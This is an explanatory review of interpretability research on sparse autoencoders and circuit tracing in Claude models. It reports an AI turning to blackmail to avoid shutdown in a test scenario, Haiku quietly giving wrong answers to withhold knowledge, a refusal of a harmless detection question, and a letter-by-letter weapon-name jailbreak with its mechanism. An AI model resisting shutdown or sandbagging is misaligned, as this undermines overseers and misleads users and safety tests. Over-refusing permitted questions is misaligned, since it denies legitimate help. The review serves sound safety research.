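Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) pursued that possibility in *Steering LLMs?*. They used posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, which users had already tagged with topics such as baseball, instead of asking a language model for labels. They looked for features that fired on posts with a given tag and rarely on others, discarded those that seemed unlikely to affect the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches. Steering with these features scored close to LoRA on AxBench but below prompting. The study is good evidence that many features steer well once someone has worked out what they do. It is less useful to a developer who needs to control a particular behaviour, because the 50 best matches may not include a feature for it.

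### Concepts that nobody has named

In all these tests, the researchers chose the concept beforehand. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (2025) argues that this explains the conflicting results. According to the paper, dictionaries work poorly for acting on known concepts but are powerful for discovering unknown ones, for which nobody has the labelled examples a probe needs.

While building their dataset, DeepMind's researchers found that one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless collection contained questions, so a classifier could have scored well without detecting harm. The researchers removed this and other accidental differences before the final tests, which probably helped the linear probes too. They were not sure they would have noticed the flaw using probes alone, unless they had read through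 the data by hand. But Kantamneni and Engels found similar flaws by training an ordinary probe and reading the texts that activated it most.

Anthropic uses dictionaries mainly for discovery. Its June 2026 *Circuits Updates* describes starting from transcripts in which a model behaves worryingly and looking for important features that were active there, which can then be used as probes on other transcripts. This is a sensible use of dictionaries, and the evidence against them as classifiers doesn't count against it. But there is also less evidence for it, because discovery is harder to score than detection. A fair test needs problems that someone knows about but the researchers running the test don't.

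### Readable features in random networks

Discovery also depends on the features being real parts of the model's computation. The usual evidence has been that people or language models can describe them. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this evidence by training sparse autoencoders on networks that had learned nothing. They made these networks by replacing the weights of the open Pythia models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with random numbers of the same average size and spread.

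They then scored a sample of features by how well automated descriptions predicted where each one fired. Features from random networks often scored similarly to those from trained ones, especially in the larger models. Both scored far above a control in which every token received fresh random numbers instead of a fixed embedding.

One explanation is that the structure comes from the text, which is already sparse. Suppose an activation is x = Dz, where z is a list of properties, nearly all zero, and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which changes the directions but leaves the same few properties active, and an autoencoder can still find them. Heap and colleagues showed with toy models that random networks can preserve this structure and may strengthen it, but they left open which effect mattered more in Pythia.

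Features from random networks mostly responded to one token or a few, in early and late layers alike, while those from trained networks became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues therefore did not conclude that dictionaries fail on trained models. Their result does undermine readability scores as proof that a dictionary works, including the averages that made features look much better than neurons. It does not affect causal tests in the same way, because even if a random network had a readable feature for Arabic, strengthening it would not make the network write Arabic.

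Averages can also mislead. Smith and colleagues describe an extreme case in which most of a dictionary's features each respond to one pair of words, while a few unreadable features do all the reconstruction. The dictionary would explain almost nothing, even though almost every feature would pass a readability test. They recommend giving more weight to features that fire often. They also found that changing the sparsity penalty could largely remove features that fire on a large share of tokens, with a small loss of accuracy.

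Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee correct features either. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues made artificial data with known features, much as *Toy Models of Superposition* had, and trained four leading types of autoencoder on it. Three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance. Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65%. Real activations may be easier or harder to decompose than this artificial data, but a figure in that range doesn't show that the dictionaries found the right features.

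### Two dictionaries from the same data

If a model has one true set of features, two autoencoders trained on the same activations should find roughly the same set. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They then paired the features of the two dictionaries to maximize their overall similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder weights and its direction both matched the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

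For one layer of a small Pythia model, 42% of about 32,000 features were shared, compared with only 30% of 131,000 features for a layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B. When the researchers trained nine dictionaries on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight. Many unmatched features were readable. One, for example, responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so they can't all be dismissed as noise.

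Overlap increased with longer training and depended on the type of autoencoder. The low figures come from a design that allows a fixed number of active features per token. Overlap was higher for autoencoders with the older penalty on total feature strength, which Anthropic used for Claude 3 Sonnet, and earlier studies of small ones had found over 90% overlap. But larger dictionaries overlapped less, and Anthropic's were far larger than any in this study, so it is hard to guess how stable they were.

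Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, but not an exhaustive list of what the model uses. This is compatible with using dictionaries to look for clues, but much harder to reconcile with Olah's hope of checking a complete list of features for signs of danger, because training the dictionary again could produce dangerous-looking features that the first run missed.

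### Features with holes

A feature that appears in the dictionary can still fail to fire when it should. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a feature in a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B that seemed to mean "starts with S". It fired on most such words but not on "short", although the model could spell "short" and a linear probe detected its first letter. A separate feature for the word "short" fired instead, having absorbed the "starts with S" feature's role. Switching off the "short" feature made the model worse at naming the first letter, but the effect was no longer significant if the researchers first removed the "starts with S" part of the feature's direction.

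The sparsity penalty causes this, just as it favoured a combined feature for "the" in physics text. One "short" feature whose direction includes the letter incurs a smaller penalty than a "short" feature and an S feature firing together, so training favours the combined feature and an S feature that does not fire on that word. Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the loss whenever one property implies another. In a toy model with four known features, the autoencoder recovered all four when they were independent. When one feature occurred only together with a second, the autoencoder's feature for the second failed to fire whenever both were present.

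They found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published, and found more of it in larger and sparser ones. Their measure probably underestimates the problem, because it counts only cases in which the general feature doesn't activate at all and a single other feature activates in its place. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for sparse autoencoders, extends the measure to partial absorption.

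Absorption is a serious fault for monitoring because a feature for deception could look reliable in every example a researcher reads, yet fail to activate on one kind of deception that has its own feature. Making the dictionary larger is the obvious remedy for missing concepts, but it tends to make absorption worse. Better training seems to help more. Matryoshka autoencoders must also reconstruct the activation using only the first part of the dictionary, which makes specific features less likely to replace general ones. Smith and colleagues were encouraged by this method and thought it had considerably reduced absorption, but they doubted that researchers could resolve all the faults of dictionaries.

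### Which features will steer the model

Even a readable, reliable feature may have no influence on the behaviour a researcher wants to explain. In Anthropic's May 2026 *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner describe two features that were active when Claude was asked the colour of grass. Both fired on the word "green" and raised the scores of similar tokens. Inhibiting one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the other had no effect.

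The two features differed in the later features they connected to. The one that changed the answer fed features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The other fed features for the numerical colour codes that programmers use, and when the researchers inhibited it and asked for the code for green, Claude gave the code for blue.

To test whether such connections help in general, they assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature would steer the model on a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates, and the researchers scored the right one's position from 0 (always first) to 1 (always last). Random ranking would average 0.5. Given only the texts that activated each feature most, Claude scored 0.457, barely better than chance. Adding the tokens that each feature made more likely improved this to 0.446. Adding the connected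 features instead gave 0.381, and all three kinds of information together gave 0.355.

Anthropic presents the work as preliminary, and it covered only ten groups, all deliberately difficult. Still, it is a striking result about the standard labelling method, which produces most of the field's feature descriptions. It may also explain some of the poor steering scores in AxBench, where researchers had selected features by labels of this kind.

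The team also tried the method on a safety test scenario in which an AI assistant could avoid being shut down by blackmailing the person responsible. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally refuses to take part. Several features related to desperation looked alike, but only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation instead of talking about it. Of these features, only that one made the model resort to blackmail when strengthened.

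## How is an attribution graph built, and how much does it capture?

Anthropic's main method for finding connections between features is circuit tracing, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues published in *Circuit Tracing* in March 2025. It produces attribution graphs, diagrams that show which features caused other features and the output for a single prompt. They developed the method on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model.

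### Training a cross-layer transcoder

Sparse autoencoders are awkward for tracing circuits because they describe the activations at one point, not how the model computes the next ones. Two autoencoder features in different layers usually have MLP neurons between them, and effects that pass through neurons don't simply add up. A transcoder avoids this by learning to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, so its features can replace the neurons. Dunefsky and colleagues had already traced circuits this way. In Anthropic's version, the cross-layer transcoder (CLT), each feature can help predict the output of its own MLP layer and every later one.

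Let xₗ be the residual stream at layer l, yₗ the true output of that layer's MLP, and ŷₗ the CLT's imitation of it. Then

aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗxₗ)

ŷₗ = D₁ₗa₁ + D₂ₗa₂ + … + Dₗₗaₗ

Eₗ contains the encoder weights, aₗ the feature activations, and Dₖₗ the directions that features in layer k write to layer l. JumpReLU outputs zero below a threshold and leaves larger numbers unchanged. Training reduces

L = Σₗ ‖ŷₗ − yₗ‖² + λ Σₗ Σᵢ tanh(c‖dₗᵢ‖aₗᵢ)

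where dₗᵢ joins all the directions of feature i in layer l into one list, and λ and c are constants. The sparsity penalty differs from the one used for Claude 3 Sonnet because tanh levels off at 1. If c‖dₗᵢ‖ is 1, an activation of 3 costs 0.995λ and an activation of 5 costs 0.9999λ. Training therefore gains almost nothing by underestimating a feature that is already strong.

The largest CLT for the research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. The largest for Haiku had 30 million, with an average of 235 active. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a CLT with 5 million features for Google's Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,800 hours on an H100, a leading AI chip at the time.

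Like a crosscoder, a CLT doesn't need a new feature for the same information in every layer, so its graphs are shorter. For the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to", separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the CLT collapsed into features in the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read but possibly less faithful. With separate transcoders, Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other over several layers, which the CLT's graph doesn't show.

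### From replacement model to graph

Replacing every MLP output with the CLT's imitation gives the replacement model. It runs on its own, with the original attention layers, but small errors in early layers grow in later ones. To explain a particular prompt, the researchers therefore build a local replacement model in three steps:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns and normalisation factors, the numbers that rescale the residual stream before a layer reads it.
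2. Freeze both, so that they act as constants.
3. At each layer and position, add an error term equal to the difference between the true MLP output and the CLT's imitation.

The error terms make the output match the original exactly, and they would do so even if the CLT captured nothing.

With everything else frozen, features affect one another's inputs only through multiplication and addition. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

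Aₛₜ = aₛwₛₜ, with wₛₜ = Σₗ dₛₗ · Jₗeₜ

Here dₛₗ is the direction that s writes at layer l, and eₜ is the encoder weights of t. Jₗ traces those weights back through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads to the source's position at layer l. The sum runs from the source's layer to the layer before the target's. It is much like the sum over paths that Elhage and colleagues used for models without MLPs, with features in place of tokens. A graph's other nodes are the prompt's token embeddings, the error terms and the possible next tokens.

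All the edges into a feature add up to its pre-activation, the input to JumpReLU. In an invented graph for the prompt "The opposite of hot is", the target is a feature for saying "cold", with a threshold of 1.

| Source | Activation | Weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "opposite" | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| "hot" | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| "weather" | 1 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Error term | | | 0.3 |
| Total (pre-activation) | | | 3.2 |

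The total is above the threshold, so the "say cold" feature has an activation of 3.2. Suppose its weight on the score of the token "cold" is 0.5, so it adds 1.6. A direct edge from "hot" adds 0.6 and another error term adds 0.3, for a score of 2.5.

Researchers can also use the graph to predict the effect of changing a feature's activation. Setting "opposite" to zero would lower the pre-activation of "say cold" to 1.4 and the token's score to 1.6. Setting "opposite" to −2 would lower the pre-activation to −0.4, which would switch off "say cold" and reduce the token's score to 0.9.

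### Pruning, grouping and testing

Real graphs can have millions of edges even for short prompts, so the researchers prune them. They take the absolute size of each edge, rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1, and call the resulting table A. The total influence along paths of every length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

In the invented graph, "say cold" supplies 1.6 of the 2.5 points entering the output, or 64%. Ignoring signs, "weather" supplies 0.4 of the 4.0 points entering "say cold", or 10%, so its influence on the output is 64% × 10%, about 6%. Pruning would remove "weather" before "hot", which has 48%. By default, the researchers keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges, which is still often hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

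Researchers then group similar features by hand into supernodes. When the research model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", three features responded to "Digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered here, so the researchers grouped the three into one supernode. No automatic method produced all the groupings they needed, which leaves considerable room for judgement.

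Because the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers test its predictions on the original model by inhibiting or strengthening supernodes. To inhibit a supernode, they usually have to set its features to negative values, as in the invented example, because setting them to zero often changes too little. The tests are less independent than they look, because direct effects between features follow almost automatically from the frozen attention and the features' own weights. The researchers learn more from checking whether the further effects appear, especially those on the model's answer.

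### From Dallas to Austin

The best-known graph explains how Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found evidence that the model both works out the state first and uses a memorised link between the two cities. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, while features for "capital" activated features for saying the name of a capital. The Texas features and the features for saying a capital together activated features for saying "Austin". The graph also had direct edges from Dallas to Austin.

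Interventions on Haiku itself confirmed the main steps. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the "say a capital" features, and Haiku named the capitals of other states. Inhibiting the "say a capital" features made Haiku answer with something other than a capital.

The researchers then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and identified the features for California. When they returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". Swapping in places that were not US states also worked, though it sometimes required stronger activations. These swaps are good evidence that Haiku represents the state as a separate step and uses it to choose the capital, but they don't establish how much of the original answer came from that step and how much from the shortcut. Lindsey and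 colleagues also found late features that lower the score of "Austin" exactly where it is the likely next word, and they were not sure why.

Ameisen and colleagues could check arithmetic more strictly, because they could record a feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. For 36 + 59, one path in Haiku estimates the size of the answer while another works out that 6 and 9 give a final digit of 5. When the researchers inhibited the features for the 6, Haiku answered 98, as though it had added 9 and 9 in the last column. But when they inhibited the features for the 9, it answered 91 instead of the 92 expected if it had added 6 and 6.

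Lookup features for pairs such as "6 + 9" provide an intermediate step that the model needs before it can represent the answer. A feature's pre-activation is the sum of one contribution from each number, so its values for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 add up to the same total as its values for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the feature fires for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also fire for at least one of the other two pairs, so it can't represent "the answer is 5" directly from the two numbers.

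Even for addition, the researchers mislabelled many features when they relied on example texts. For example, they mistook a "6 + 9" feature for one that represents answers ending in 5. They could correct these labels using the full table of sums, but nobody has an equivalent for features about refusals or dishonesty.

### How closely the graphs fit the model

Ameisen and colleagues reported several measures of fit, which answer different questions:

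| Measure | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement model's top token matches the original's | 50% | Research model, on tokens it predicted correctly with under 80% confidence |
| Error in imitating MLP outputs | 11.5% and 21.7% | Research model and Haiku |
| Completeness: share of inputs to important nodes that don't come from error terms | 0.80 | One example graph |
| Replacement: share of influence that traces back to the prompt without starting at an error term | 0.61 | The same graph |
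| Rank correlation between predicted and actual effects of one feature on another | 0.72 | 20 prompts |

The 50% figure excludes easy tokens, so it probably understates how often the two models agree on ordinary text. It also excludes tokens that the research model got wrong, and those may be the ones a safety researcher most wants to explain. In the example graph, 39% of the influence on the answer started at error terms, which nobody can interpret. Separate transcoders for each layer did much worse on the same prompt, with a replacement score of 0.37.

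The correlation of 0.72 suggests that the graphs are a fairly good guide to what individual features do. But when the researchers perturbed both models in the same way, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8) and diverged considerably over further layers. Larger CLTs were no better on this test and perhaps slightly worse. Many successful interventions changed several features at once, at whichever layer gave the largest effect. Such interventions are a fair test of a graph's rough account, but not of the thousands of precise predictions it contains.

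Lindsey and colleagues estimated that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then showed only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. When the method worked, a trained researcher could usually get the overall picture in one to two hours, which is fast for this kind of research. But a quarter is a poor success rate for an audit, because a researcher who finds nothing alarming in a graph may have missed a problem. Lindsey and colleagues said that finding no problems should only modestly reduce suspicion of a model.

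### What the graphs leave out

The frozen attention patterns cause the most obvious gap. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and Haiku later has to complete "Aunt", the graph shows an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer "Sally", but not why the model attended to that earlier word. Induction heads explain this, and the 2021 work on small models had already shown how, so Ameisen and colleagues conceded that their method was in this respect a kind of step backward.

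Graphs also contain only active features, but an answer may depend on a feature that others have switched off. For example, familiar names suppress Haiku's features for being unable to answer. To find such suppressed features, the researchers compared pairs of prompts, one with a famous name and one with an invented name. This method works only if researchers already suspect what to vary. In other cases, error terms obscure the computation. When the researchers gave Haiku a request for malware with scrambled spelling, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so they could not trace what had triggered the refusal.

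A graph also explains only one prompt. Reverse engineering requires connections that hold for every prompt, and a CLT seems to offer them, because the direct weight between two features at the same position is always the same:

Vₛₜ = (Σₗ dₛₗ) · eₜ

Interference makes the weights between features hard to interpret. Millions of features share the residual stream, so nearly every pair has some weight between them, even if the two are never active together. A significant share of even the largest positive weights connected features that were never active together in a sample of about 150 million tokens. Ameisen and colleagues filtered the weights by multiplying each one by E[aₛaₜ]/E[aₜ], the average activation of the source weighted by that of the target, and many more of the top connections then made sense. But this filter relies heavily on which features occur together, and it handles inhibition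 badly because a feature that always suppresses another is never active at the same time.

Features that are too narrow make general circuits even harder to find. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active for all twelve. Someone who described the mechanism from one prompt could easily miss most of the features that do the same job in other prompts.

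### Tracing attention

In July 2025 Anthropic partly closed the gap in attention. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, wrote each head's score in terms of features instead of tokens. If the residual stream at each position is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of them:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢbⱼ dᵢᵀQᵀKdⱼ + terms for biases and errors

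Here aᵢ is the activation of feature i at the current position, bⱼ is the activation of feature j at the earlier position, and dᵢ and dⱼ are the features' directions. With 100 active features at each position, there are 10,000 pairs, so researchers read only the largest terms.

Researchers also need to know which attention heads carried each edge. A cross-layer transcoder can't easily provide this, because the number of possible routes through the heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. Kamath and colleagues therefore used sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer of heads. But this made effects through the MLPs nonlinear again, a problem that transcoders had solved.

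The new graphs explained why Haiku repeated "Sally" after the second "Aunt". At that word, the attention heads matched names in general and names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from what these heads could match at "Sally", Haiku stopped copying the name and suggested common names for aunts instead. They had to edit 3 to 10% of all the heads, probably because other heads compensated when only a few stopped attending to "Sally".

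The method also revealed a mechanism the researchers had not expected. When Haiku was asked whether a banana is yellow, some attention heads attended to "banana" when the colour was right and others when it was wrong, and the model did not seem to recall the colour and compare it with the one in the question. Replacing yellow with red in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads helped check whether 18 + 5 = 23.

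For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, Haiku's heads attended to the option 1945 because of a "correct answer" feature there, but error terms hid how the model had computed that feature. The method also explains a head's score at each position but not the competition between positions that softmax creates. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) describes an alternative that directly splits the query and key spaces into meaningful parts and measures how much of each score those parts leave unexplained.

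### Counting characters on a curve

In October 2025 Anthropic's researchers found a case in which features were correct but needlessly complicated. Many documents limit the width of their lines, so a model has to predict when a new line starts. Suppose the limit is 50 characters and the current line has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs nine characters including the space, so it doesn't fit. Haiku receives only tokens, yet it predicted such line breaks reliably by the third line of a text.

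Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, began with an attribution graph that included features for the position in the line, the width of earlier lines and the distance left. Ten features represented the position, each active over a range such as 35 to 55 characters. When the researchers averaged the activations for each character count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a smooth, twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation. Each of the ten features corresponded to a stretch of this curve. A separate direction for every count would have used too many dimensions, while a straight line would have made neighbouring counts hard to tell apart.

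Attention heads compare two counts by rotating one curve against the other. In a simplified version, each count is a point on a circle, 2° further round for every character, so a line width of 50 is at 100° and a position of 42 is at 84°. A head that rotates the position by 16° aligns the two points, which gives the maximum inner product, cos 0° = 1. At position 30, the angle between them after rotation is 24° and the product is 0.91. The head responds most when about eight characters remain. Several heads with different rotations together give a more precise estimate, which the model combines with the length of the predicted next word.

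The researchers confirmed that the curve matters by replacing the count on the aluminum prompt with other counts. Changing only those six dimensions changed where Haiku broke the line. They had made little progress when they first studied the task with probes and interventions alone, because they were looking for slightly different quantities from the ones Haiku represents. That failure is one of the better arguments for starting with a graph. But dictionaries also create extra pieces, which Gurnee and colleagues called a "complexity tax". The simpler explanation came from people who recognised a familiar variable and measured its curve by hand, which is much harder to do for a concept like honesty.

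It is unclear how common such curves are. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026), Bassi and Tomar tested four other ordered quantities in three open models. They found similar curves when a model could work out the quantity from the tokens themselves. When the model had to combine information from several positions or extract it from meaning, the representations had more dimensions or no coherent shape. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* compares open models on the line-break task itself and reports that size alone does not determine how well they do it.

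### Outside tests and open tools

Other researchers could soon check the method themselves. In May, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library built by participants in its Fellows Program with the research group Decode Research. The website Neuronpedia lets people make and explore graphs without writing code. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes the library, which handles models with up to 14 billion parameters and needs only one prompt. By August, researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind had replicated and extended the work, and Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues collected the results in a joint report on Neuronpedia.

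It is useful to test the method on a mechanism that people already understand. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* did this with GPT-2 Small, an old OpenAI model, using prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Earlier researchers had found neurons that raise the model's scores for years after the starting date and lower its scores for years before it. Goodfire trained a CLT with 589,824 features, and the resulting replacement model predicted the same token as the original model 59% of the time.

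The most influential features did favour later years, and finding them took much less manual work than the original study, but the resulting account was messier. One leading feature favoured numbers above 60 whatever the starting year, so it could support 62 as an answer even when the war began in 1790. Another affected the scores only when the starting year was 11. A feature that favoured even numbers after odd ones also fired in phrases such as "pros and cons", where an opposite comes next. One fairly influential feature favoured small numbers, the reverse of what the task requires.

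Goodfire chose the features from a single prompt and measured each one's effect separately, so averaging over many prompts might have given clearer results. The replication supports using graphs to find relevant parts of a model quickly. It is weaker evidence that a CLT divides the computation the way the model does, since the known neurons followed a more general rule than many of the features that replaced them.

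Work in 2026 has made the method easier to use but has not removed its main weaknesses. *CLT-Forge* (2026) presents an open library for training CLTs at scale, which is the most demanding step for outside groups. Neuronpedia now also includes Google DeepMind's transcoders for the Gemma 3 models and a Fudan University project that adds interpretable attention to circuit tracing. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) tested the approach on an image model. Replacing only the late layers preserved the model's accuracy well, but replacing all layers at all positions reduced it. CLTs did about as well as separate transcoders for each layer.

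Researchers may not need a transcoder. In Anthropic's 2025 comparison, CLTs clearly beat the model's own neurons on every measure. But Arora and colleagues repeated one of the Haiku case studies in another model, using only neurons and a better way of calculating attributions, and got similar results. Graphs built from neurons also have no error terms. Lindsey and colleagues had themselves called circuit tracing a stepping stone and did not expect CLTs to be the best way to understand models in the long term.

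## Which safety-relevant mechanisms has circuit tracing found in Claude?

Besides the Dallas example, Lindsey and colleagues published nine case studies based on attribution graphs, eight on Claude 3.5 Haiku and one on a version of it trained to have a hidden goal. They called these cases existence proofs because each shows that a mechanism operates on particular prompts, not that it is common. They also chose cases where the method had worked. The best evidence comes from interventions on the model itself. The researchers labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects of changing them, so they could not adjust the labels to suit the results.

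### Why Haiku invents some answers

A model trained only to continue text will name a sport for anyone. Haiku chose pickleball when completing a sentence about the sport played by Michael Batkin, a made-up person, but when a user asked it the same question as an assistant, it apologised and said it had no record of such a person.

In the graph for the apology, features that fire on any conversation between a user and an assistant directly activated a group of "can't answer" features, so declining to answer seems to be Haiku's default. Features for unfamiliar names activated the "can't answer" features further. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for Jordan activated a group of "known answer" features, which suppressed both the unfamiliar-name features and the "can't answer" features, and Haiku answered "Basketball".

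Interventions supported most of this account. When the researchers forced the "known answer" features on for Batkin, the probability that Haiku would begin a refusal fell from 99.7% to 9%, and its most likely answer became chess. According to the graph, strengthening the "unknown name" features should have made Haiku decline the question about Jordan, but it still answered "Basketball". Most of the interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activations, which Lindsey and colleagues took as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism.

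The circuit helps explain why Haiku, when asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, named a famous one he did not write. Several "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar, and when the researchers strongly inhibited them, Haiku declined to name a paper. Haiku declined to answer when asked about Josh Batson, a co-author of the study, but when the researchers forced the "known answer" features on, it credited him with a non-existent book, "The Batson Principle".

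These features may therefore track whether Haiku recognises a name rather than whether it has learned the fact the user wants. Language models were already known to invent citations, and Ferrando and colleagues had used sparse autoencoders to find features for known and unknown names. The new finding is the circuit connecting such features to the answer. The evidence for it covers four names, and nobody measured what share of Haiku's invented answers it explains.

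### How Haiku refuses a harmful request

Haiku would write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach or with ammonia, but not with both, because the mixture gives off a toxic gas. In the graph for the refusal, features for the dangers of mixing the two activated features for harmful requests. These activated features for refusing, which promoted "I", the first word of Haiku's standard apology. The researchers then removed groups of features one at a time:

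| Features removed | What Haiku wrote |
|---|---|
| Dangers of mixing bleach and ammonia | The advertisement, with a warning later on |
| Harmful requests | Something closer to a public safety notice than an advertisement |
| Conversation between a user and an assistant | An immediate warning |

The last result makes sense because the assistant and refusal features normally suppress a group of features for warning the user. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that training had pushed Haiku so strongly towards its standard apology that it left out a warning, which would also have been appropriate.

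The researchers tested this finding more widely than most, using graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts. Several dozen features were consistently influential, and they fell loosely into several groups, which suggests that refusal is more complicated than a single switch. Features for particular harms, such as blackmail and assassination, fed into general features for harmful requests. Dictionaries trained only on general text, like that used in a model's initial training, contained very few refusal features. The researchers therefore suggested that Haiku learned about separate harms in its initial training, and that its later training as an assistant connected them to refusal.

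Researchers have found similar mechanisms in other models. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* examined borderline requests that Gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model, was willing to answer. Strengthening a feature for infectious disease made the model refuse one of them on disease-related grounds. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) also identified features that control refusal in two open chat models. All this work explains behaviour that developers had trained on purpose and could already see.

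### Why one jailbreak worked until the end of a sentence

Another case concerned a jailbreak that partly worked. The prompt disguised the name of a weapon, so that Haiku had to assemble the word from separate letters, and asked how to make one. Haiku wrote the word, gave a sentence of instructions and then refused to continue. The graphs suggested how this happened:

1. Before Haiku wrote the word, separate features each promoted some of its letters. Their effects combined only in the output, so no feature for the weapon was available to trigger a refusal.
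2. Once the word was on the page, features for explosives and features for giving instructions were both active. But the features for making such a weapon, which trigger the refusal of a direct request, were not.
3. These features became active only when Haiku restated the request in its own answer. By then it had begun a sentence, and it usually completed the sentence grammatically. The probability of refusing at that point was about 5%.
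4. At the end of the sentence, features for harmful requests combined with features for starting a new sentence, and Haiku began its refusal with "However".

Interventions supported the second step. Immediately after the word, the researchers activated a feature for making the weapon, and Haiku refused at once. When they instead activated more general features for the weapon, the probability of a refusal never rose above 6%, no matter how strong the activation.

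The fourth step was harder to confirm. Switching off the new-sentence features made Haiku carry on with the instructions, as expected. But when the researchers switched them off with the attention patterns frozen, Haiku refused directly, so the important effect must have passed through attention, which the graph leaves out. The graph still led to a correct prediction, as discouraging Haiku from ending its sentence made the jailbreak somewhat more effective.

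Lindsey and colleagues had expected Haiku to tend to continue once it had started to comply, but they had not expected the end of a sentence to matter so much. A developer might respond by training models to break off mid-sentence. It is unclear how much this would help, because jailbreaks work in many different ways and the study covers only one.

In Anthropic's April 2025 *Circuits Updates*, Chen and Lindsey traced why Haiku refused a failed version of the same jailbreak, which spelled the weapon's name with spaces between the letters. They expected the refusal to depend on features for making the weapon, but the graph showed almost no influence from the word "make". This suggested that Haiku would also refuse a harmless question with the same spelling, so they asked how to detect the weapon. Haiku replied that it does not give advice about creating explosives. Tests that used only Haiku's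 outputs confirmed that the odd spelling made it refuse more often.

In this case, circuit tracing revealed a fault the researchers had not been looking for, although it was excessive caution rather than a danger. The graph could not explain the fault because much of the input to the harmful-request features came from error terms. Chen and Lindsey also found that some published feature examples were misleading. For instance, one feature that seemed to be about making bombs also fired on usernames and code containing the word "bomb".

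### Right answers that Haiku withholds

Haiku sometimes responds to a harmful request by giving a wrong answer instead of refusing. In Anthropic's November 2025 *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues describe a test of 129 two-choice questions, all of which Haiku answered correctly. When a statement before each question suggested that the user would do something harmful with the answer, its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the same as guessing. This matters because a user would not know that anything had been withheld, and a model that hides its abilities this way could also make a safety test misleading.

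The researchers tested three explanations and found evidence against two. A feature for correct answers was still more active on the right option in about 93% of cases, so the harmful statement probably hadn't changed which option Haiku represented as correct. The attention heads that normally fetch the right option were often already attending to the wrong one, which suggests that the error didn't come from a later part of the network reversing a correct choice.

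The evidence supported the third explanation, that refusal features interfere with these heads. Normally, a feature for needing an answer matches the feature for correct answers, which raises the attention score of the right option. The harmful statement also activated a "refuse and redirect" feature, which elsewhere fires when Haiku detects harm and offers a safer alternative. Wherever this feature interacted with features for detecting harm, it lowered the score. The effect was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random feature pairs.

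In an invented example, the right option gains 5 points for being correct and loses 4 for looking harmful, which leaves 1. The wrong option gains 2 and loses 0.5, which leaves 1.5, so the head attends more to it.

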